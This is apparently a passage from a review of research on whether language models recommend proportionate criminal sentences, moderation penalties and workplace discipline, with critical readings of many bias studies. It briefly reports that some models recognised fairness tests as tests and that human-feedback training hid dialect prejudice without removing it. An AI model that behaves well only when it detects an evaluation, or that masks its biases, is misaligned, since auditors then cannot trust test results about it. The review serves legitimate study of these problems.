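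Averaging across models would also be misleading. If one model adds 8% to women's sentences and another removes 8%, the average difference is zero, but a court that uses only one of them would still get an 8% bias.

### How a model could inherit bias from courts

The level of the court is the best example of a pattern that models could have learned from real judgments. Eleven models gave significantly longer sentences when the case was before a higher court, and none gave significantly shorter ones. Sentences were about 2% to 10% longer in a high court than in a primary court.

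Higher courts normally hear more serious cases, so longer prison sentences appear more often in their judgments. A language model learns to predict text from any detail that helps, whether or not that detail is legally relevant. A model trained on many judgments could therefore come to associate the words "High People's Court" with longer sentences. Because JudiFair changes the court but not the crime, this association would add months to the sentence for an equally serious crime.

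The prompt told models to treat any sentencing factor it didn't mention as nonexistent, so they should not have taken a higher court as a sign of aggravating facts missing from the description, even though a human reader might make the same inference.

Inherited bias could also make a model look more accurate. Suppose courts give men 24 months and women 20 months for the same theft, and nothing about the crimes justifies the difference. A model that has learned this pattern and recommends 24 and 20 months matches the courts exactly. A model that recommends 22 months for everyone treats men and women equally but differs from the courts by two months in every case, so a tester who chose the model closest to the courts would choose the biased one.

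Hu and colleagues found that models with smaller errors tended to have a larger number of significant biases, which they interpret as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The correlation is fairly strong across all 15 models (−0.70, calculated from their results table), but much of it comes from LFM 40B, which had by far the largest error and the fewest significant biases. Without that model, the correlation falls to −0.42, which could easily be chance with only 14 models. DeepSeek R1-32B also doesn't fit the pattern, because it had the smallest error but fewer significant biases than most.

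Randomness could also explain the correlation. A model that answers erratically will often be far from the court's sentence, and its noise will hide any consistent difference between groups. It would then appear inaccurate and unbiased without having avoided any bias in the courts' records. The temperature results fit this explanation, since raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made the models less consistent and reduced the number of significant biases.

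Inheritance explains the effect of court level well, but it does not explain why six models were harsher on women if, as Hu and colleagues say, human decision-makers tend to be more lenient towards them.

Neither larger nor newer models were significantly less biased. However, the models came out within about a year of each other, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

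### Sexual orientation and stated reasons

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* (2026) examines the effect of a defendant's sexual orientation, which few sentencing studies have covered. The researchers collected 3,236 valid answers from six models, also varying the offence, the jurisdiction and the prompt. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the gap but did not remove it.

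The gap appeared mostly in scenarios where the context drew attention to sexual orientation. This makes the gap harder to interpret, because orientation can be connected to facts that affect blame. If a gay man hits someone who has been shouting homophobic abuse at him, the provocation may justify a lighter sentence. A fair comparison would give the heterosexual defendant an equally serious provocation, and any gap that remained would be a clear disparity.

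JudiFair mostly found the opposite. Where the defendant's sexual orientation had a significant effect, most of the models gave gay or bisexual defendants sentences about 1% to 5% longer. The two studies used different cases and prompts, so there is no reason to expect the effect to run in the same direction in all models. A court would have to test the model it intends to use, on the kinds of cases it hears.

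None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, even though the recommended sentences differed. Anyone who relies on stated reasons to detect bias could therefore miss it. Suppose a model recommends 30 months for one robber and 26 for another who did the same thing, and justifies both sentences by citing the victim's injuries and the robber's clean record. Each explanation would look sound to a judge who read it alone, and the difference would appear only when someone compared the two cases.

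An explanation need not describe how a model reached its number, so the missing references do not prove that the models concealed a motive. But the result weakens rules that depend on explanations, such as the explainability requirement in India's draft court rules, because a model could give a plausible account for every defendant and still sentence one group more harshly.

### Race and guilt in a mock trial

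The best-known experiment on defendants' race with models from this period concerns guilt, not punishment. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on people in 2023, this time with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as jurors in a sexual assault case. The case had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations, and whether the accuser had waited 5, 20 or 35 years to report the assault. Each model judged every version 32 times, giving 2,304 responses in total.

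Both the models and the human participants leaned more towards guilt for White defendants than for Black ones. On average, the models rated the probability of guilt slightly higher than people did (64% against 59%), but they convicted in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people. Higher ratings of guilt therefore did not lead to more convictions, and there is even less reason to assume that they lead to longer sentences.

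Sun and colleagues tried to find out why race mattered by asking the models further questions. Part of the effect was associated with answers about whether the crime fitted a racial stereotype, and part with the black sheep effect, in which people judge wrongdoers from their own group more harshly. The second explanation fits poorly because a language model has no race. The models' answers to these questions are also generated text, so they have the same weakness as the reasons models give for a sentence.

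People showed the same pattern, so the models may have reproduced attitudes common in their training text. The study used only one case, and the effect could differ for a burglary or a drug offence.

### Sex and birthplace in Polish theft cases

Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, studied criminal sentences. They gave Polish indictments for smartphone theft to Mixtral, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, and varied the defendant's sex, birthplace or education. Their abstract reports significant biases by gender and ethnicity, but the gender results are much weaker than that suggests.

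| Model | Men (months) | Women (months) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8.86 | 6.58 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.00 | 5.85 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 2 | 4.97 | 4.48 | 0.669 |

None of the differences in prison terms was statistically significant, which usually requires a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. Only Llama's suspended sentences differed significantly, at 23.4 months for men and 20.9 for women. The disparities in the later theft study by Struniawski and colleagues mainly concerned women with children.

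Unlike GLM 4's 1% difference for non-local defendants, Mixtral's difference between men and women is large but uncertain. Its sentences for women were 26% shorter, which would be a serious disparity if real. But its sentences for men ranged from 0 to 40 months for essentially the same theft, and that much variation can produce a large gap by chance. The gap would have counted as significant under the looser 10% threshold that Hu and colleagues used, but more answers are needed to tell whether it is real.

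The birthplace experiment compared defendants born in Warsaw with those born in Middle Eastern and African cities. Foreign-born defendants often received shorter sentences. Gemma sentenced foreign-born women to 2.4 months on average and women born in Warsaw to 4.5 months, a significant difference. The figures for Mixtral are unreliable. They are almost identical to Llama's, matching to the second decimal place in several rows, so one set is probably a copying error.

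Mixtral also gave people with a legal education 5.3 months, compared with 8.0 for those with a technical secondary education. Jobs and wages varied along with education, so any of the three could have caused the gap. Under von Hirsch's account, social class doesn't affect how serious a theft is. If anything, people with a legal education have less excuse for not knowing the law.

### Dialect and the death penalty

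All of these experiments stated the defendant's group or gave a direct clue to it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used only the person's dialect as a clue. It tested 12 versions of older models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model read a text in either African American English or Standard American English and then made a judgment about the speaker. For example, one text had "I be so happy" in the African American English version and "I am so happy" in the Standard American English version.

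In a hypothetical case of first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. The prompt didn't mention race, and the statements were unrelated to the murder, so they had no bearing on how serious it was.

When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more positive answers. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose developers had trained them with human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. These two models' strongest associations were all positive when the question named African Americans and all negative when only the dialect was present. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training concealed the models' prejudice without removing it. Testers who only asked about race directly would therefore have missed this prejudice.

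Later models still show dialect bias, although the follow-up studies did not ask them for criminal sentences. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, with the same meaning in the two dialects, for traits such as intelligence, aggression and politeness. The models rated the African American versions more negatively, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. A similar effect could arise if a court asked a model to compare two co-defendants who spoke different dialects.

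Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse. They also trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but did so less reliably when it compared tweets side by side.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated African American and Nigerian vernacular English with more negative words about housing applicants. Together, the two studies make it plausible that dialect still affects punishment, since a model that rates a speaker as more aggressive may also rate them as more blameworthy. Testing this would require repeating the murder experiment on current models.

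### Newer models in hiring, lending and medicine

The strongest evidence that models can treat groups equally comes from outside criminal justice. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B) to assess job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose names signalled their race and sex. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated each person, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four people.

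The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups before collecting the data, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants overall, and the rates for Black and White applicants differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. Being first on the list had an effect at least comparable to that of belonging to any group.

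The ranking test also shows that an obvious swap can fail as a test of bias. The models ranked four applications equal every time when only the names differed. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness in particular. The models usually identified such requests as tests of fairness or bias when asked what they were for. Vohra and Ravikiran relied instead on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality, because the models rarely recognised those as tests.

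Young and Matthews reached a similar result for pain treatment. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' pain ratings were nearly equal across groups. The result for opioid decisions is less certain, because one part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's group. Depending on the configuration, the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

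These results are good reason not to assume that every current model discriminates by race in every task, but they do not show that current models would sentence fairly. Names are a weaker signal of race than a case file that states the defendant's ethnicity, and people may also read them as signs of class. A five-point rating is also too coarse to reveal many small differences that would be visible in sentences measured in months.

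Vohra and Ravikiran's least sensitive test could detect effects as small as 0.22 standard deviations. If sentences for a crime had a standard deviation of 24 months, that would be more than five months, so a sentencing audit with the same sensitivity could report no significant bias even if one group's sentences were several months longer than another's. Running JudiFair's cases on the newer models would show whether they have improved or whether sentencing is a harder test.

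### Overcorrection

Several results suggest that models sometimes favour groups that usually face discrimination. Six models in JudiFair gave ethnic minorities shorter sentences, Gemma was more lenient towards women born abroad, and heterosexual defendants received longer sentences than LGBTQ ones. Young and Matthews found few significant differences within a single model, and those favoured Black patients. Training that discourages prejudice may have led some models to favour these groups instead of treating everyone equally, which researchers call overcorrection.

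The sexual orientation result is the most suggestive, because a model that simply imitated human prejudice would probably have punished LGBTQ defendants more, not less. Stamp (2023), in *No Pride, All Prejudice*, argues that US death-penalty cases need safeguards against evidence of sexual orientation that serves only to prejudice the jury.

Overcorrection cannot explain the longer sentences that six models gave women in JudiFair, unless developers' efforts to reduce bias worked differently for sex than for ethnicity. In the mock trial, human participants were also harsher on White defendants, so the models' harshness could reflect human judgments rather than overcorrection. The best test would compare the same model before and after the training meant to reduce bias. If the gap in favour of a group appeared only afterwards, the training would be the likely cause.

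A model could also show both overcorrection and the older prejudice. It might recommend lenient sanctions when a file states that the defendant is Black and harsh ones when the defendant's statement is in African American English. That would fit the results from Hofmann and colleagues, but not those from Kondapally and colleagues, who found more bias when the prompt named the dialect. An audit that used only one kind of clue could miss one of the two problems.

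Favouring a disadvantaged group is still a disparity in sentencing. Von Hirsch's parity requirement applies to every offender, so a heterosexual man who serves four extra months for the same robbery has a valid complaint. A model that sees only the case file cannot determine whether the police or the courts treated this defendant unequally, and nobody can challenge a hidden adjustment. Both are problems for the view, which some people would accept, that unequal recommendations can offset such treatment.

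Even if a model recommends equal sentences for every group, judges may follow its recommendations for some defendants and not for others. Judges in Virginia have used software (not a language model) that scores an offender's risk of reoffending and recommends alternatives to jail for those at low risk. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a study of more than 50,000 convictions found that judges who used the software imposed markedly less jail time but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

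## Do models choose measured sanctions when they moderate online content?

A moderator must decide whether a post breaks a rule and, if it does, how to respond, which might mean a warning, removal of the post, a suspension or a permanent ban. Most studies test only whether language models can spot violations, so there is little direct evidence on whether they choose measured penalties. Wrongly flagging a post still matters for proportionality, because any penalty is too severe for a user who broke no rule.

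### Spotting violations and choosing penalties

A moderation system can use a language model to detect violations without letting it choose the sanction. In the research platform that *VIRENA* (2026) describes, a model can judge whether each message breaks a rule, but the researcher decides in advance whether the software will flag the message, delete it or show a warning. The researcher also sets how many violations lead to a ban. With a threshold of three, a user who posted three mild insults would be banned, while one who posted two death threats would not. Those outcomes would be disproportionate even if the model had judged every message correctly.

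According to *FlexGuard* (2026), most moderation systems built on language models still classify content as either safe or unsafe. Some then predict how severe the unsafe content is. A severity score helps rank penalties, but someone still has to decide whether content with a given score should lead to a warning or a week's suspension.

In *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) had six open models check more than 50,000 posts from Mastodon, a social network made up of independent servers with their own rules. The models scored each post's compliance, justified the score and suggested how to comply, which human experts found reliable and useful. Some servers allow nudity and others forbid it, so a model has to apply the local rules to judge a post correctly. But a compliance score doesn't determine whether the user should get a warning or a ban.

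A direct test would offer a model the full list of penalties, then vary the user's record and the seriousness of the post. The 2023 punishment game had a similar format but was not about online moderation.

### How training labels can make a model harsh

Developers often train moderation models on examples that people have labelled, and the question they ask the labellers affects how harsh the model becomes. A descriptive label records whether a post contains a feature, such as obscene language, while a normative label records whether the post broke a rule against it. If the rule bans exactly that feature, the two labels should agree.

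In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that models often don't choose measured sanctions. The researchers wrote four simple codes, for clothing at work or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each code banned three features and had 2,000 items to judge. For each item, 20 people who never saw the code said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of the three. Another 20 people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

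The descriptive labels produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was clearest for borderline items. The two groups differed significantly on 38% of all meals and 63% of the meals that people found contentious.

Balagopalan and colleagues also told a third group about the setting without showing them the rule, since an outfit can show too much skin for an office but not for a party. This group's labels still differed from those of the people who applied the rule, so missing context does not fully explain the gap. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation can harm someone in a way that a wrong description does not.

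Researchers trained an image model, ResNet-50, and a small language model, ALBERT, on each set of labels, and compared the results with people's judgements about the rules. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels wrongly reported more violations than those trained on the other labels. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. The evidence is weakest for online comments, where some tests found no significant difference in accuracy.

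This result predates the way many platforms now use language models. ALBERT learned its task from the labels, but a platform can now put its written policy into a prompt and ask whether a post breaks it, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes. Asking this normative question directly may avoid the problem. The problem could return if the platform turned its policy into a checklist, asked the model about each feature and removed every post that had at least one. A model may also have learned the same tendency from descriptive labels in its own training data. A platform could check by asking the same model both the descriptive and the normative questions about the same posts and comparing the number of violations.

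### Disputes among Reddit moderators

Human moderators also disagree about whether a post should stay up. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities over the five years up to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The communities, most of them political or controversial, had all chosen to publish their moderation logs. The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators had taken conflicting actions on it.

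The reported rate of one disputed case in seven seems too high. It comes from a figure of 13.5%, which is a share of moderation actions, not of cases, and every disputed case contains at least two actions. Disputes can therefore make up at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs.

Moderators disagreed relatively often about trolling, where they have to guess the user's intention, and seldom about formatting rules. How much blame a user deserves also depends on intention, so in many disputed cases the right penalty is probably as unclear as whether the user broke a rule.

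Bots started many of the disputes. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the content 95% of the time, and a human moderator usually restored it. Many of these bots were simple keyword filters. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". Another removed a friendly comment that began "fellow europoor here" because "europoor" was on its list of racist terms. A language model that understood the comments could avoid both mistakes.

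Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on a sample of 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model received a comment along with the community's name, description and rules, and chose whether to approve or remove the comment. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong removals and wrong approvals. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on a balanced sample.

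| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

On disputes between humans, the models scored roughly at chance or below. They did better on disputes involving a bot, probably because the bot's mistake was often obvious. Even on undisputed cases, their scores were too low to justify letting them remove comments unsupervised, let alone ban people.

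But the test was harder than a moderator's real job because the models saw each comment without the surrounding conversation or the user's history. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If the test sample included such comments, their text would give little clue to the decision. Also, none of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026.

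Alipour and colleagues argue that better models may not help much, because the disputes between humans are intrinsically harder. They measured difficulty by how well another language model could predict the final decision from the comment's text. This is good evidence that the text alone often contains too little information, but much weaker evidence about how a model would do if it could also read the thread and the user's earlier posts.

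Issuing a warning as a compromise in a disputed case fits badly with von Hirsch's account, in which the penalty depends on how serious the wrong was, not on how sure the moderator is that it happened. A warning does little harm to an innocent user, but it is still undeserved, and it is too lenient for someone who made a real threat.

### Rare violations and false alarms

A detector that makes few mistakes can still penalise mostly innocent people, because violations are rare on real platforms. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages for the study, all from a single day in September 2022.

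Suppose a detector caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. Out of a million tweets, it would correctly flag about 2,600 and wrongly flag about 10,000. If the platform automatically suspended the author of every flagged tweet, about four in five of those suspensions would be mistakes.

Tonneau and colleagues found the same problem in real detectors. They tested several specialised classifiers and GPT-5.1, and none combined a high detection rate with a low share of false alarms. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. The detectors performed particularly poorly on non-European languages, so a fully automatic system would also treat people unequally depending on the language they wrote in.

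Most of the tweets that the classifiers wrongly flagged used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Some others quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. Someone who repeats a slur to report abuse could therefore face the same penalty as the abuser, even though only the abuser is to blame.

The specialised classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the classifiers can help choose which tweets a human should review first.

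Twitter's moderation decisions would be a poor benchmark for a model. Five months after the tweets appeared, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Explicitly violent tweets were no more likely to be offline than other hateful tweets, although only a large difference would have been detectable in this sample. A model trained to copy these decisions could match them closely without learning anything about which posts were worse.

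### Graduated sanctions

Many platforms use graduated sanctions, which start with a warning and get harsher as a user breaks more rules. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. YouTube begins with a warning, then temporarily restricts posting after each strike, and removes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. Facebook also begins with a warning, then temporarily limits particular features for strikes two to six, and blocks the user from posting for longer and longer periods after further strikes. *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale* (2026) finds similar graduated sanctions in some games, including the wrestling game WWE 2K25.

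A warning gives users a chance to learn the rules, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires one before some suspensions. But basing penalties only on the number of violations ignores how serious each one is. Unless YouTube makes exceptions, a user who posts a death threat as a first violation gets a warning, while a user who posts a fourth crude joke can lose their channel.

Detection errors also accumulate when repeated violations bring harsher sanctions, so an error rate that sounds low for a single removal can be unacceptable. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of innocent comments and three flags lead to a ban. If the errors are independent and the flags never expire, a user who posts 200 innocent comments has a 32% chance of being banned.

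Practitioners have similar complaints about platforms' penalties. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who worked on or studied content moderation. Participants criticised platforms for reducing moderation to a choice between leaving content up and taking it down, and for giving every offender the same penalty. They said uniform penalties are too harsh on well-meaning users and too lenient on persistent offenders. Uniform penalties are an extreme form of Model Y's fault in the worked example, where its sentences were too close together.

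One participant proposed giving first-time offenders about 24 hours to undo the damage before they received a strike, except in cases of severe harm or malicious intent. Another, who had studied reoffending on several platforms, said repeat offenders were a very small share of users who broke the rules. A third presented a pyramid of responses based on the criminologist John Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation. Under this model, platforms would add stronger measures as the risk of harm grew, and reserve penalties such as device bans for users who kept breaking the rules after being given chances to change.

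The participants gave intention different weights. A volunteer moderator on the streaming site Twitch said that, with 1,000 people active in a chat, she had to consider how a message affected everyone else and couldn't worry about what its author had meant. That may be the only practical way to keep a live chat civil, but as a basis for choosing penalties it ignores culpability, which on von Hirsch's account determines the seriousness of a wrong together with harm.

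Blackwell recruited people partly through existing relationships, and most were Western and highly educated. Their views are informed opinions about how penalties work rather than measurements, and they predate platforms' access to models like GPT-4.

Even mild moderation may depend on the threat of a severe penalty. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) analyses personal experiences of moderation on Twitter, Pinterest and DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Grimm considers DALL·E 2's moderation exhaustively punitive and Pinterest's relatively light, but users of all three could lose their accounts. One person's experience can't show how often suspensions are undeserved, but it suggests that a test of moderation should record the penalties a system threatens as well as those it imposes.

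### Choosing actions by their effects

A platform can also ignore the ladder and choose whichever response is likely to work best. Wilson and colleagues built a system at Meta, called Predictive Response Optimization (PRO), that does this for each account. PRO, which is not a language model, learns from past cases to predict how much abuse would follow each possible action and how much the action would reduce activity or prompt complaints. It combines these predictions into a score for each action and picks the action with the best score.

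A simplified version of their spam example shows how the choice works. Suppose the platform considers blocking one genuine post as bad as allowing five spam posts. Accounts A and B have each posted the same amount of spam. If the platform does nothing, each will publish 40 more spam posts and four genuine ones. The platform can also disable the account or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. The table gives the predicted harm of each action.

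| Account | No action | CAPTCHA | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 spam + 5 × 1 genuine = 15 | 5 × 4 genuine = 20 |
| B | 40 | 35 spam + 5 × 1 genuine = 40 | 5 × 4 genuine = 20 |

The CAPTCHA would stop most of A's spam but hardly any of B's, so A gets the CAPTCHA and B loses the account, even though they did the same thing.

Meta tested PRO in 2023 on scraping, the automated collection of data from its sites. On both Instagram and Facebook, PRO could do nothing, temporarily disable the account, send it through a recovery process for hacked accounts, log out only the suspicious session, log out every session, or log out every session and then allow only one at a time. On Instagram, it could also show a warning, send a code by text message or show a CAPTCHA.

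The two-week Instagram experiment placed about 546,000 suspicious accounts under PRO and as many under the existing rules. PRO reduced scraping by 59% without reducing the number of days people used their accounts. Bug reports, which Meta treated as a sign of mistaken penalties, rose by 12%, but the increase was not statistically significant. On Facebook, scraping fell by only 4.5%.

Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the rules that PRO replaced. Instagram's rule disabled any account whose score passed a threshold and did nothing to the others, while Facebook's also sent some accounts through the recovery process. The large gain on Instagram is therefore partly evidence that a choice between a severe penalty and none works badly, as Blackwell's participants had said. The gain is weaker evidence that PRO's method would work for harassment or hate speech, where the harm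 is much harder to count than requests for data.

Choosing an action because it works is also different from choosing it because the user deserves it. When Meta added the price of text messages to PRO's costs, spending on them fell by 80% because the system switched to other actions wherever it could. Some users therefore got a different response for a reason unrelated to their conduct. Counting lost activity against an action could have a similar effect, by making the system less likely to disable a daily user's account than that of an occasional user who did the same thing.

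PRO also deliberately adds some randomness to its predictions so that it can keep learning. This violates parity, because two nearly identical accounts can receive different actions, but it helps PRO adapt. Scrapers learned to get around Instagram's new warning within weeks, and PRO cut its use of the warning from 13% of cases to 4% without anyone rewriting the rules.

How much this matters depends on the action. A CAPTCHA is a minor inconvenience and conveys little blame, so there is little wrong with showing it to the accounts it is likely to stop. Disabling an account is much closer to a punishment. Someone who sentences to prevent future harm could accept treating A and B differently, but von Hirsch could not.

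A platform could combine the two aims by using the seriousness of the violation to narrow the choice of sanctions and predicted effects to choose among those that remain. In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) simulated a moderator that does something similar, using a scoring rule that lowers the score of actions too harsh or too lenient for the violation. They deliberately chose this over a fixed limit, so their moderator may still choose a disproportionate ban if the predicted benefit to the platform is large enough, whereas limiting retributivism would forbid that ban regardless of its benefits.

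A language model could supply the seriousness ratings that such a system needs. The ratings would have to be reliable for the worst posts, where the platform is choosing between a suspension and a permanent ban, but Sachdeva and Boudol found that 2026 models rated those posts least reliably.

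## How do models handle workplace discipline and private disputes?

Employers, like platforms, have a range of penalties, usually running from a warning through suspension to dismissal. The EU's AI Act treats systems used for dismissal decisions as high-risk, but nobody appears to have published an experiment in which language models choose between these penalties for the same misconduct, whether or not the employee's name is changed. In the closest studies, researchers have asked models about hiring, management, or whether one dismissal is moral. There is more evidence on private disputes, where a model has to estimate how much money one party owes another. Its estimates are often far from what courts award.

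### Two legal tests of a fair penalty

Employment law already has ways to judge whether a penalty was fair. Supervisors in the US government weigh twelve considerations called the Douglas factors, named after a case decided by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals. According to the MSPB's *Determining the Penalty*, the Board drew the factors from earlier court rulings and from decisions of the Civil Service Commission, which used to review penalties.

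The first factor in the Department of Energy's *The Douglas Factors* is the nature and seriousness of the offence, including how it relates to the employee's duties and whether it was intentional. This is close to von Hirsch's combination of harm and blame. A guide from AFGE, a union of federal employees, also lists the employee's disciplinary and work records, consistency with other penalties, mitigating circumstances, potential for rehabilitation and available alternative sanctions, among other factors. Rehabilitation concerns the future rather than the offence, so von Hirsch would give it little influence on severity.

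Some agencies also publish tables of penalties. Under the US Department of Agriculture's table, reproduced in APHIS's *HRDG 4752*, managers should apply the suggested penalty unless they have a substantial reason to depart from it, but must still judge each case on its merits.

British employment tribunals apply a looser test in unfair dismissal claims, asking whether dismissal was within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer. One reasonable employer might dismiss and another might give a final warning, and the tribunal may not substitute its own preference. The US Merit Systems Protection Board likewise leaves the choice of penalty to the agency unless the penalty goes beyond what is reasonable. Under both approaches, as in limiting retributivism, one offence can have several fair penalties.

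### One offence, two employees

Suppose two clerks each deliberately claim pay for four hours they did not work. The first has a clean record after 15 years' service. The second has already had two warnings for doing the same thing. The table shows how some of the Douglas factors apply.

| Factor | First offence after 15 years | Third offence after two warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Deliberate, small loss | Deliberate, small loss, repeated |
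| Disciplinary record | Clean | Two warnings |
| Work record | Long service counts in the clerk's favour | Depends on service the case doesn't mention |
| Notice of the rule | General rules only | Two personal warnings |
| Potential for rehabilitation | Probably good | Two chances have failed |
| Alternative sanctions | A reprimand or short suspension may be enough | The mildest has already failed |

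A reprimand or a short suspension seems proportionate for the first clerk, and dismissal is much easier to defend for the second. Both cases involve the same amount of money, so a model that based its recommendation only on the loss would recommend the same sanction for both.

Other missing facts could change either answer. Falsifying a timesheet is worse if the employee's job is to approve other people's timesheets, and dismissal would look inconsistent if a colleague had recently received a five-day suspension for the same conduct. A penalty chosen without these facts is based on assumptions about them, so a good answer might include a request for the facts or give a range of penalties.

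The British test alone would be a weak benchmark for a model. Deliberately claiming unearned pay is dishonest, and a tribunal might accept dismissal even for a first offence. A model that recommended dismissing both clerks could therefore pass in both cases while ignoring 15 years of good service. The test also detects only sanctions that are too harsh, because employees who are only warned don't bring unfair dismissal claims.

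The two clerks differ in several ways, so a tester couldn't tell which difference caused the gap between their penalties. The tester could add a third clerk who also falsified three timesheets, but whose employer discovered them all together and never gave a warning. Comparing this clerk's penalty with the second's would show the effect of the warnings. To measure the effect of long service, the tester could change only the first clerk's service from 15 years to one.

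### Asking whether a dismissal is moral

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested whether models contradict themselves when the wording of a moral question changes. In one of its four scenarios, company policy requires a manager to dismiss employees after repeated violations, but an employee who meets the criteria has shown genuine remorse and has difficult personal circumstances.

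The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all small by 2026 standards. Each answered nine versions of the question, three appealing to duty, three to consequences and three to virtue. Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers then checked each pair of answers within the same moral approach for contradictions.

In the dismissal scenario, the study found four contradictions in 27 pairs, or 15%. None were among the nine pairs about duty, three were among the nine about consequences and one was among the nine about virtue. The study's headline rate of 78% comes from a different scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia.

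Even 15% may be too high, judging by the example that Nokhiz and colleagues work through. One prompt called leniency merciful, the other called dismissal a sign of integrity, and each asked whether the action it described was morally correct. The answer to the first was that dismissal might be the only correct option if the company valued strict adherence without exception. The answer to the second was that dismissal might be justified, but that the manager should first consider alternatives such as extra support. A manager could follow both pieces of advice by considering the alternatives and then dismissing the employee. The researchers also attribute these answers to Llama, although they record a contradiction only for Mistral in their results table.

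The prompts asked whether an act was morally correct, which leaves room for two acts to be acceptable, as the range of reasonable responses does. Neither answer committed the model to a penalty, so the experiment can't show whether it would have dismissed the employee.

### Personnel questions in opposed framings

Mirror-image claims avoid part of this problem, because two opposite claims can't both be true. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put such pairs to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. For example, one claim was that male managers tend to be more effective than female managers, and its mirror image swapped "male" and "female". The study covered six topics in 12 languages and collected 43,200 answers, scored from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement.

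Guey and colleagues report that all ten models favoured female managers, but this overstates the result for most of them. GPT-5.2 averaged −2.00 on the claim favouring men and has a printed score of +0.98 on the claim favouring women, which the researchers interpret as partial endorsement. However, their method reverses the sign of answers to the second claim before averaging, and GPT-5.2's overall score of −0.51 is the average of −2.00 and +0.98. The printed +0.98 must therefore already be reversed, so GPT-5.2 disagreed with both claims, but less strongly with the one favouring women. Eight other models show the same pattern.

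Some models agreed with two opposing claims. Llama 4 Maverick tended to agree that a five-day week benefits organisations more than a four-day week (+0.51), but also that a four-day week benefits them more (+1.10). If it did the same with discipline, a manager who asked whether dismissal was better than a final warning could get a yes, and so could a colleague who asked whether a final warning was better. It is better to ask a model to choose from the full list of penalties, whether testing it or using it for discipline.

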